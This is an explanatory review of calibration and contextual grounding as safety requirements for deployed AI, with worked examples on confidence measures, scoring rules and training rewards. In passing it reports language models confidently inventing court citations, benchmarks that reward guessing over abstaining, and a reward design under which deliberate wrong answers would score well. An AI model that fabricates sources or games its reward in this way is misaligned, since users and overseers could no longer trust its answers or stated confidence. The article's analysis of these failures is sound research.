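# Calibration and contextual grounding as safety requirements for deployed AI systems: definitions, measurement and evidence on harm

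## What the two terms mean and why they are treated as safety requirements

People who build, buy or oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly ask for calibration and contextual grounding. A system is calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. Contextual grounding concerns what an answer is based on, but its meaning is less settled. Some people mean that the answer follows the documents the system received, while others mean that it suits the person and place it is for. Much of the current discussion is about large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large quantities of text and produce text in reply to a request. Both properties also matter for older kinds of AI, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of disease.

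### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

If a system answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right, it is calibrated at that level. If it gets only 50 right, it is overconfident. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weather model, where it should rain on 70% of the days for which the model forecasts a 70% chance of rain. In general, a fraction p of the predictions that a calibrated system makes with confidence p are correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). The confidence may be a percentage that the model writes out, a probability from its internal workings, or the amount of hedging in its prose.

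Calibration is defined over a set of answers, so a single answer given at 70% confidence reveals little about it, whether right or wrong. To judge whether a system meets a calibration requirement, an evaluator needs a set of cases with known answers, and the result may not hold for a different set.

Calibration is separate from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, unlike one that is right 90% of the time but always reports certainty. Ren and colleagues compared chat models on a broad multiple-choice exam and found a correlation of only 20.1% between accuracy and a standard measure of calibration, so the more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes calibration collapsing in a hospital when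 a crisis changes the mix of patients, even though headline accuracy holds.

Discrimination is how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the confidence levels themselves are inaccurate. Imagine two systems that each get 70 answers out of 100 right. The first gives every answer 70% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which 30 answers to check. The second gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one. Its confidence is far too high, but a user who learned to distrust everything below 95% would catch every mistake.

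Medicine needs both. *Before the Clinic* (2025) points out that clinicians cannot set sensible thresholds for action if predicted risks are systematically too high or too low. For example, if doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more, but only 5% of those given a 20% risk fall ill, many people will receive treatment they do not need, however well the model ranks patients by risk.

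*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "miscalibration" much more broadly, sorting a range of LLM failures into four kinds of it. Only one, semantic miscalibration, is a mismatch between confidence and correctness. A model shows probabilistic miscalibration when it should pick a random number between 1 and 10 but picks 7 more than 60% of the time. It shows distributional miscalibration when it falls back on clichés where many answers would be valid, and metacognitive miscalibration when it uses a thousand tokens (word fragments) to work out 2+3.

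Hu and colleagues consider the objection that these four problems have separate causes and remedies, and reply that all four come from a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. That diagnosis may be right, but it does not help much with writing a requirement, because a test for clichés has little in common with a test of whether answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Below, "calibration" has only the narrow meaning.

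### Two meanings of contextual grounding

Contextual grounding, in product documentation, means support from a supplied text. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building applications on language models, offers a contextual grounding filter to catch hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two tests. A response is grounded if it is accurate "based on the source", with any new information counted as ungrounded, and relevant if it addresses the user's question. If the source lists the capitals of Britain and Japan and the user asks about Japan, the reply that Japan's capital is London is ungrounded, while the reply that Britain's capital is London is grounded but irrelevant. In another of AWS's examples, a bank customer asks what a checking account costs, and the response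 correctly quotes the late-payment charge on a credit card.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, describes a similar feature in *Prevent Inaccuracies in LLM Outputs with Contextual Grounding*. The feature flags any response with information that is absent from the supplied context or contradicts it. Both vendors present the check as a guard against factual error, but because it only compares the response with the supplied context, it works as one only to the extent that the context is accurate.

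The source text is often supplied through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to base its answer on.

Researchers who study AI in clinics and workplaces often focus instead on whether an answer fits the person, the place and local practice. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, want medical models whose reasoning is "grounded in the patient's context", and use the term contextual error for output that looks appropriate given the medical record but is wrong because the model lacked or misread the context. They credit RAG with reducing hallucinations but note that it can retrieve only what the database holds, and that good data are especially hard to obtain for marginalized groups, low-resource regions and speakers of less common languages. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*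 (2026) reports a similar complaint from small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Participants received text based on non-local assumptions and had to rewrite it, substitute local sources or, in some cases, stop using the feature.

Grounding has two meanings that need separate names. Source grounding means that the documents or data supplied to the model support the claims in its answer. Situational grounding means that the answer fits the person involved, the place where someone will use it, and the rules and practices that apply there.

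A study of wound care shows how far apart the two can be. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) had 73 skin cancer patients practise dressing a mock wound while talking to a voice assistant that a researcher operated behind the scenes. Of the 160 questions that called for a reply, 67 (41.9%) depended on something the written procedure could not settle, such as whether the object in the patient's hand was the tape. The researchers then put the recorded questions to seven LLMs, first with only the conversation and basic instructions, then with the full 14-step procedure, and finally with a vetted aftercare handout as well. They scored the replies with a judge model, a language model that scores another model's outputs, and checked a random tenth of its verdicts against two human annotators.

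The average error rate fell from 68% to 55%, so authoritative documents helped, but most of the errors remained. Adding the procedure also made six of the seven models more likely to bring in a later step before anything showed that the patient had finished the current one. None of the models could see the patient, and nobody could fairly expect them to identify the tape, but they were marked down partly for answering as if they could.

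Some papers use "grounding" in other senses. *ACCORD* (2026) applies "contextual grounding" to agents, systems that take actions through software tools, and means that an action which changes something should be based on what the agent has observed. An agent can fail at this by contradicting information it already has, which resembles a failure of source grounding, or by acting before it has looked up what it needs, which is closer to missing context. *Controlling Context* (2025), a study of generative AI in chip design and other high-precision work, uses "grounding" for the social world in which a text has its meaning. It seems hard to test a product against that directly, but it helps explain why a model can handle words correctly and still miss what they mean in a particular office.

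### A benefits chatbot with the wrong country's rule

Suppose a charity runs a benefits chatbot for people on both sides of a border. In the northern country, people can claim a housing benefit if their savings are below 10,000. In the southern country, the limit is 6,000. A woman in the south with savings of 8,000 asks whether she can claim. The chatbot retrieves the northern leaflet, quotes it correctly and tells her with 90% confidence that she can claim.

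The answer has complete source grounding. By AWS's definitions it is relevant as well, since it addresses her question, and her question did not mention a country. It has no situational grounding and it is wrong for her. Small changes to the story produce the other combinations:

| What the chatbot does | Source supports the answer | Answer fits her situation | Answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
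| Quotes the northern leaflet and tells her she can claim | Yes | No | No |
| Retrieves the northern leaflet, but gives the southern limit from its training data and tells her she cannot claim | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quotes a southern leaflet in which a misprint puts the limit at 9,000, and tells her she can claim | Yes | Yes: right country, her own savings | No |
| Quotes the correct southern leaflet and tells her she cannot claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

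A filter that enforces source grounding would block the correct answer in the second row and pass the false one in the third, because comparing an answer with the leaflet cannot reveal a misprint in the leaflet.

None of this shows whether the chatbot is calibrated. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and is right for all 900 northern users and wrong for all 100 southern users. The chatbot is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, because 90% of its answers are right, yet every southern user has received a wrong answer with high confidence. It has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. If it instead reported 95% confidence to northern users and 60% to southern users, the 60% would be badly overconfident, since all the southern answers are wrong. But its discrimination would be perfect, and the charity could send every answer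 below 80% to a human adviser.

A similar error to the wrong-country one occurs in radiology. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* gives LLMs clinical cases and asks which scan to perform. In one condition, the prompt contains only the case, so the model has to choose a guideline itself. In another, the prompt names the guideline to apply, such as the New Orleans Head CT Criteria. The paper also tests attaching the complete guideline, which supplies a source after someone has already decided which one is right.

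### Why a wrong answer needs a warning

The usual argument for treating calibration as a safety matter concerns the errors that remain after a system has become fairly accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. One expresses less confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong, which warns users to check them, while the other sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. People tend to act on answers that sound confident and double-check those that sound hesitant, regardless of which are correct, so confident mistakes are harder to catch and more likely to do damage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of an LLM that invents court decisions and cites them with complete confidence. Hedging every answer does not solve the problem, because users still cannot tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

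The argument also applies to agents. When several models work in a chain, confidence can determine whether the system acts, asks the user or stops, and an overconfident mistake at one step passes into the next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense wrote a position paper and ran no experiments of their own. Their case also depends on a person or program changing its behavior in response to the confidence signal.

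Source grounding offers a similar safeguard, since a reader who has the document can check the claim against it. Situational failures are harder to spot from the answer alone. The woman in the south could open the leaflet, find the limit of 10,000 exactly as quoted, and become more confident in the answer.

Developers do not consistently treat calibration as a safety property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reported calibration, though OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks for calibrated uncertainty in the constitution it published in January 2026 to set out how Claude should behave. However, it lists calibration under honesty and covers being "broadly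 safe", which concerns human oversight of AI, under a separate heading.

### Safety in the strict sense

One reasonable complaint is that "safety" has come to cover almost anything desirable in an AI system. Fearnley and Habli (2025) make a careful version of it in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of words such as "bullying" and "trauma". They start from the definition used in safety science, the discipline behind engineering standards for cars and industrial equipment, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the word has since spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as lowered emotional wellbeing.

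Fearnley and Habli decline to call this wider concept of safety progress or regress. It draws attention to harms that engineers used to overlook and pushes people to specify which harm they mean. But they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept becomes operationally meaningless. They also cite the risk of safetywashing, Ren and colleagues' term for passing off gains in general capability as gains in safety. Calibration is exposed to this risk because the Brier score, which many people use to measure it, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across the chat models that Ren and colleagues compared. A developer could therefore report a better score when the model had only become more accurate.

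Fearnley and Habli do not discuss calibration or grounding, but their baseline suggests asking which harm each property helps to prevent, and how. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) build the same question into their method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. A safety requirement on a machine-learning component exists to control the component's identified contribution to a hazard of the whole system, and it has meaning only within that system and its operating environment. In their driving example, the car must detect pedestrians correctly from 50 metres before a crossing. To meet that requirement, the box the model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the person.

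A hospital assistant might answer questions about drug doses and pass any answer below 80% confidence to a pharmacist. The hazard is an overdose. If the assistant is overconfident, wrong doses skip the pharmacist, so a calibration requirement controls part of that risk. It would not control the risk if there were no pharmacist, or if no person or software used the confidence score. Source grounding is justified as a safety requirement if a dose that departs from the hospital's approved list could injure someone, and situational grounding is justified if the right dose depends on the patient's weight or kidney function.

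The benefits chatbot is a borderline case. Its error may cost the woman money or leave her with a debt to repay, and on the strict view someone would have to show that such losses lead to one of the listed harms, such as illness. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a broader conception, common among AI safety researchers, on which the field aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems generally. The chatbot's error would count on that view without further argument. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, take a position between these two. They keep the engineering norms of sensitivity to context and proportion to risk, but want the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, to address privacy and equity as well. Habli co-authored all three University of York works cited here,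 so the strict baseline, the method and the wider safety case are not independent views.

Asking what the hazard is also helps because a grounded system can still be unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an LLM that advised clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators found that 99% of its responses were in line with local clinical guidelines and judged only three culturally or contextually inappropriate. But they judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and in 67 of those cases the clinician appeared to have adopted some or all of the advice.

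## Getting a confidence estimate from a deployed model

To check whether a chatbot is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, evaluators must first choose how to measure its confidence. A language model has no single measure of confidence, so evaluators use several signals, which differ in what they measure, what access to the model they need and how much compute they require.

| Confidence signal | What it consists of | Access needed | Extra cost |
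|---|---|---|---|
| Token or sequence probability | The probability the model gave to the words of its answer | The model's token probabilities | Almost none |
| Verbalized confidence | A number or phrase the model writes when asked | Text only | A few more words, or one more request |
| Agreement across samples | How far repeated answers to one question agree | Text only, for the simpler versions | Several more answers, plus comparing them |
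| Trained probe or predictor | The output of a second model that learned from past right and wrong answers | Internal states for a probe, text for a separate classifier | Labelled answers and training, then little for a probe but a second model run for a classifier |
| Hedging and refusal | Doubt in the wording, or no answer at all | Text only | Interpreting the wording |

### Token and sequence probabilities

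A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12. To compare answers of different lengths, evaluators often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. In this example, the result is 0.9 for both answers.

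A model computes token probabilities for every answer, but a company that sells access to the model may not reveal them. Evaluators also have to choose which tokens count as the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this choice changes the measured confidence even on multiple-choice questions.

More fundamentally, token probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A model that is sure of the city may still divide its probability among the three phrasings, so each looks doubtful. Models that reason before answering can have the opposite problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that such a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning. It then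 mostly copies that answer into its final response, so the probabilities are high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### Stated confidence, hedging and refusal

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from different families on 100 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. It measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The stated confidences scored 0.956 and 0.937, which is very good, but the models made only 17 errors between them, so the figures could easily shift with more questions.

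The stated confidence also depended on how the request was worded. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, the scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If a system had accepted only answers scoring above 0.8, the new wording would have reversed 4% to 9% of its decisions. Tests of verbalized confidence therefore need to use the deployed system's exact prompt.

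Hedges and refusals are the confidence signals most users get without asking. They are hard to score, because someone has to decide which percentage "probably" stands for, and a refusal gives only a yes or no. Stated percentages need no such conversion. But for both hedges and stated percentages, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a bad score could mean either that the model has no internal representation of its uncertainty or that it has one and expresses it badly.

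### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and see whether the answers agree. Simple matching runs into the "Paris" problem again, so Farquhar and colleagues group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a language model or a smaller specialized model can judge. The spread across groups is the semantic entropy:

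H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the benefits chatbot answers ten times when asked for the savings limit in the southern country. Seven answers mean 6,000, two mean 10,000 and one means 8,000. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. To turn 0.80 into a percentage, someone has to compare past entropy values with how often the answers were right.

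This version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also needs each answer's probability, which it uses as a weight (*OpenHalDet*, 2026). Both versions require many comparisons of meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and ten answers make 45 pairs, each of which needs checking in both directions. The procedure in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids some of these comparisons by comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group.

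Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten answers per question on 30 combinations of task and model. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when shown its own answer. For longer texts, they broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

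Grouping answers by meaning requires judgment. For a question about when a television service launched, the method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, so it wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

Meyer and colleagues got a different ranking, in which agreement with three extra answers scored 0.765 and 0.790, well below the models' stated confidence. The results may be compatible, since three extra answers allow only a coarse score, and Farquhar and colleagues worked mainly with older models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral). Farquhar's group also noted that P(True) improved with model size and might become more competitive.

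Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, their word for errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They say it does not help with errors a model makes consistently. Taking more samples will not remove this limit. For six of the 17 errors in Meyer and colleagues' small test, all the extra answers agreed with the wrong answer.

### Trained probes and predictors

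A probe is a small model, often a single linear equation, that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether the language model's answer is right. The developer trains it on answers that people or software have already marked as right or wrong. A separate classifier makes the same prediction from the question and the answer, and can be as large as the language model. Some probes instead predict semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the language model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes how these probes work from a single answer, which avoids the repeated sampling.

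Predictors do well on questions like those in their training data but are much less useful on other questions. Farquhar and colleagues found this when they trained a predictor on one dataset and tested it on another. A probe that a hospital trains on cardiology questions may not work for dermatology.

### One model, several confidences

Damani and colleagues' results show that confidence signals for the same answers can differ widely. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence. The model answered 63% of the test questions correctly. They then compared several confidence signals for the same answers by calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage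 points.

| Signal | AUROC on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Token probabilities were the best of the four at separating right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA, but as percentages they were far from the model's actual accuracy. The probe's percentages were much closer on average, but they barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A vendor could truthfully report a calibration error of 0.07 for this model while its users read stated percentages with an error of 0.37.

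Users and other software usually receive only the generated text, without the token probabilities. An agent that takes over a task from another model also receives only the text, unless its developer has built a way to pass the probabilities along. If a nurse is supposed to act on a confidence percentage stated in the text, that percentage needs testing, even if the token probabilities are well calibrated.

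### How post-training can damage calibration

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to follow instructions, please human raters or solve problems (post-training). Pretraining favors calibrated probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for a weak form of this claim. If a model put too much probability, overall, on the responses it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and a fully trained model should have no such easy improvement left. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this argument. They show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

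The same work contains a result about pretrained models that are calibrated in the sense that their output matches the statistics of their training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has learned that a date belongs there but has no pattern from which to work out which one. A finished system can still answer only when its confidence is high and be right as often as it claims, so the result does not support the claim, sometimes made, that calibrated models must hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

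Post-training usually optimises for goals other than calibration. In the usual reinforcement learning for mathematics or programming, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a sound derivation. Training on human ratings can also make a model shift its confidence towards whatever the user believes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that the chat format also contributes to miscalibration, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

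The damage is clearest on tasks the model wasn't trained on. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the usual reward and measured its stated confidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on mathematics but rose from 0.34 to 0.48 on other kinds of question. A developer who tested only mathematics would have concluded that training had improved calibration.

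### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 20% chance, for example, guessing earns an average of 0.2 points and abstaining earns 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one could give partial credit. A developer who selects models on these scores will tend to select models that guess.

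*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

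One simple way to reduce hallucination is to have the model answer twice, judge whether its two answers agree, and abstain if they do not. In a test on four leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, this reduced errors for all four. It also reduced accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would have placed the safer system lower.

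Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, including the penalty for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only above a known level of confidence. With the rule stated, the two-answer method raised the score of every model at every penalty they tried. When a right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

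The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of the hallucination in current products it explains, because the experiment shows which systems score best under a given rule and does not measure how developers responded to leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that abstains well under a written rule may still guess without one.

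### Training that rewards accurate confidence

If the usual reward encourages overconfidence, a developer can change the reward. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses almost nothing.

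Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Reporting 100% confidence scores 0.20 on average, while reporting 60% scores 0.36, the highest average possible for that answer. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, reporting p gives the highest average score, which is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

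If the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, replaced the squared term, a model could earn 0 by giving an answer it was certain was wrong and stating 0% confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, so the training would favor deliberate mistakes.

On HotpotQA, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the usual reward, while accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other tasks, RLCR reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21. Despite this large improvement, an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still too wide for most decisions that depend on the stated confidence.

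Lee and Lee's method, published in October 2026, builds on RLCR by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between the two confidence levels. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for confidence in its reasoning. Across the three models they tested, the method reduced calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from between 0.20 and 0.28 with RLCR to between 0.16 and 0.19.

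Their comparison also shows a loss of accuracy that the proof does not predict. A Llama model trained on mathematics with RLCR reached 52.1% accuracy on mathematical tasks, compared with 59.5% with the usual reward and 56.7% with the newer method. The proof describes the best possible behavior under the reward, which actual training may not reach. All of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so both the benefit and the loss of accuracy could differ in the much larger models that most people use.

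### What models learn about their own errors

Good calibration after training does not show what the model has learned to detect. To investigate this, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models, whose parameters are public, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

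Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of the gain may come from the change in how the researchers measured confidence, since they used a probe after training instead of asking the models to state it.

They then compared the trained confidence with two things it might be tracking, accuracy and output consistency. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option. Output consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on a single option and 0 when it spreads it evenly across the options. A model that always picks the same wrong option has a consistency near 1 and an accuracy near 0.

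Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the models' confidence resembled their consistency. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence tracked accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99 for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. On medical topics absent from its training, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence tracked consistency instead.

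The difference matters most for mistakes that a model makes every time. On many medical questions that Qwen3.5-9B reliably got wrong, its trained confidence was far too high. The model also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although its real accuracy on many questions was lower. Yax and colleagues suggest this happens because a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and then nothing inside it distinguishes the two.

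Suppose nearly all the benefits chatbot's training text about housing benefit came from the northern country. If asked about the southern limit without a leaflet, it might answer 10,000 every time. Repeated samples would agree perfectly, the token probabilities would probably be high, and a predictor trained on other subjects could well rate the answer as likely to be correct. To find the error, the charity needs information from outside the model, such as the southern rules or a set of southern questions with known answers. Training a predictor on those questions could also help, since confidence did follow accuracy on questions similar to the training data.

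Yax and colleagues used small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models may do better. Their results are partly encouraging, because consistency is a useful guide where a model is usually right, and it was the signal that still worked on new subjects.

### Confidence and repeatability

Sampling methods use repeatability as evidence of confidence, but the two are different properties. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), released by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, tests repeatability with 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising. The researchers ran 18 models repeatedly and compared how often a model succeeded at least once with how often it succeeded every time.

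The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at just over 92%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the one-in-four score and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These results probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers built each set of variants from a prompt that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

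The exam does not score confidence, so a good result would not establish calibration. A model would get full marks for answering every prompt correctly on every run, even if it was badly underconfident and reported only 60% confidence. A model that always reported 95% confidence and was wrong on 5% of runs would lose marks despite being calibrated. The leading models could solve every family at least some of the time, so repeated sampling can probably expose many of their remaining errors. But checking only whether answers agree would miss a consistent error, such as that of the chatbot that gives the northern limit every time.

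## Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator gives the system a set of test questions and records its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. The confidence should be the signal that users or software will act on. The evaluator uses these pairs to draw a reliability diagram and compute the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, and reports discrimination alongside them. The evaluator then repeats these steps for each type of task and each group of users.

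Correctness can be harder to establish than confidence. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key and computer programs have tests, but evaluators often rely on a judge model to decide whether free text is correct. Errors by the judge model then look like miscalibration. If a system is right 95% of the time, as it claims, and the judge rejects one right answer in 20, the measured accuracy is about 90% and the system seems overconfident by five points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat open-ended text as the main unsolved problem in measuring calibration, because many answers may be valid and neither confidence nor correctness has an agreed definition.

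### ECE and the Brier score in a worked example

Suppose the charity builds a new version of its benefits chatbot that states one of three confidence levels, and tests it on 1,000 questions with known answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Error in the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 too high |
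| 0.55 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 too low |

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are correct against the stated confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. This chatbot has two points below the diagonal and one above. The diagram shows which confidence levels are off, but unless it also shows the number of answers at each point, a reader may mistake chance variation in a small group for real miscalibration.

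ECE reduces the diagram to one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

For the chatbot, this is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.08, so its confidence is off by eight percentage points on average.

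ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. To find out, an evaluator can subtract overall accuracy from average confidence, which here gives 0.85 − 0.78 = 0.07, indicating overconfidence overall. A small number of confident wrong answers can also have little effect on ECE. Ten answers in a thousand, all given at 99% confidence and all wrong, add only 0.01 even if they have a bin to themselves.

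The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

where N is the number of answers, p is the confidence in an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 0.95 adds 0.9025 to the sum and a right one adds only 0.0025. Over all 1,000 answers, the chatbot's score is 0.1705.

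The Brier score uses the same squared penalty as the calibration reward in the previous section, so it also favors a system that reports its true probability of being right. This property makes it a proper scoring rule, unlike ECE.

### Why a low ECE proves little

The charity could get a perfect ECE without learning anything about its chatbot's errors. The chatbot is right on 78% of the questions, so if it reported a confidence of 0.78 for every answer, all the answers would fall into one bin with a gap of zero. The Brier score would rise slightly, from 0.1705 to 0.1716.

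Suppose the charity instead corrects each level separately, replacing 0.95 with 0.85, 0.75 with 0.70 and 0.55 with 0.60. ECE is again zero, but the Brier score falls to 0.1635. A standard decomposition of the Brier score explains the difference:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right at each confidence level. Despite the name, a high value is bad. For the original chatbot it is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.0070. Resolution is the average squared distance between the share right at each level and overall accuracy, so it is high when the levels separate right answers from wrong ones. For the same chatbot it is 0.6 × 0.07² + 0.3 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0081. Uncertainty is accuracy times one minus accuracy, 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, and does not depend on confidence.

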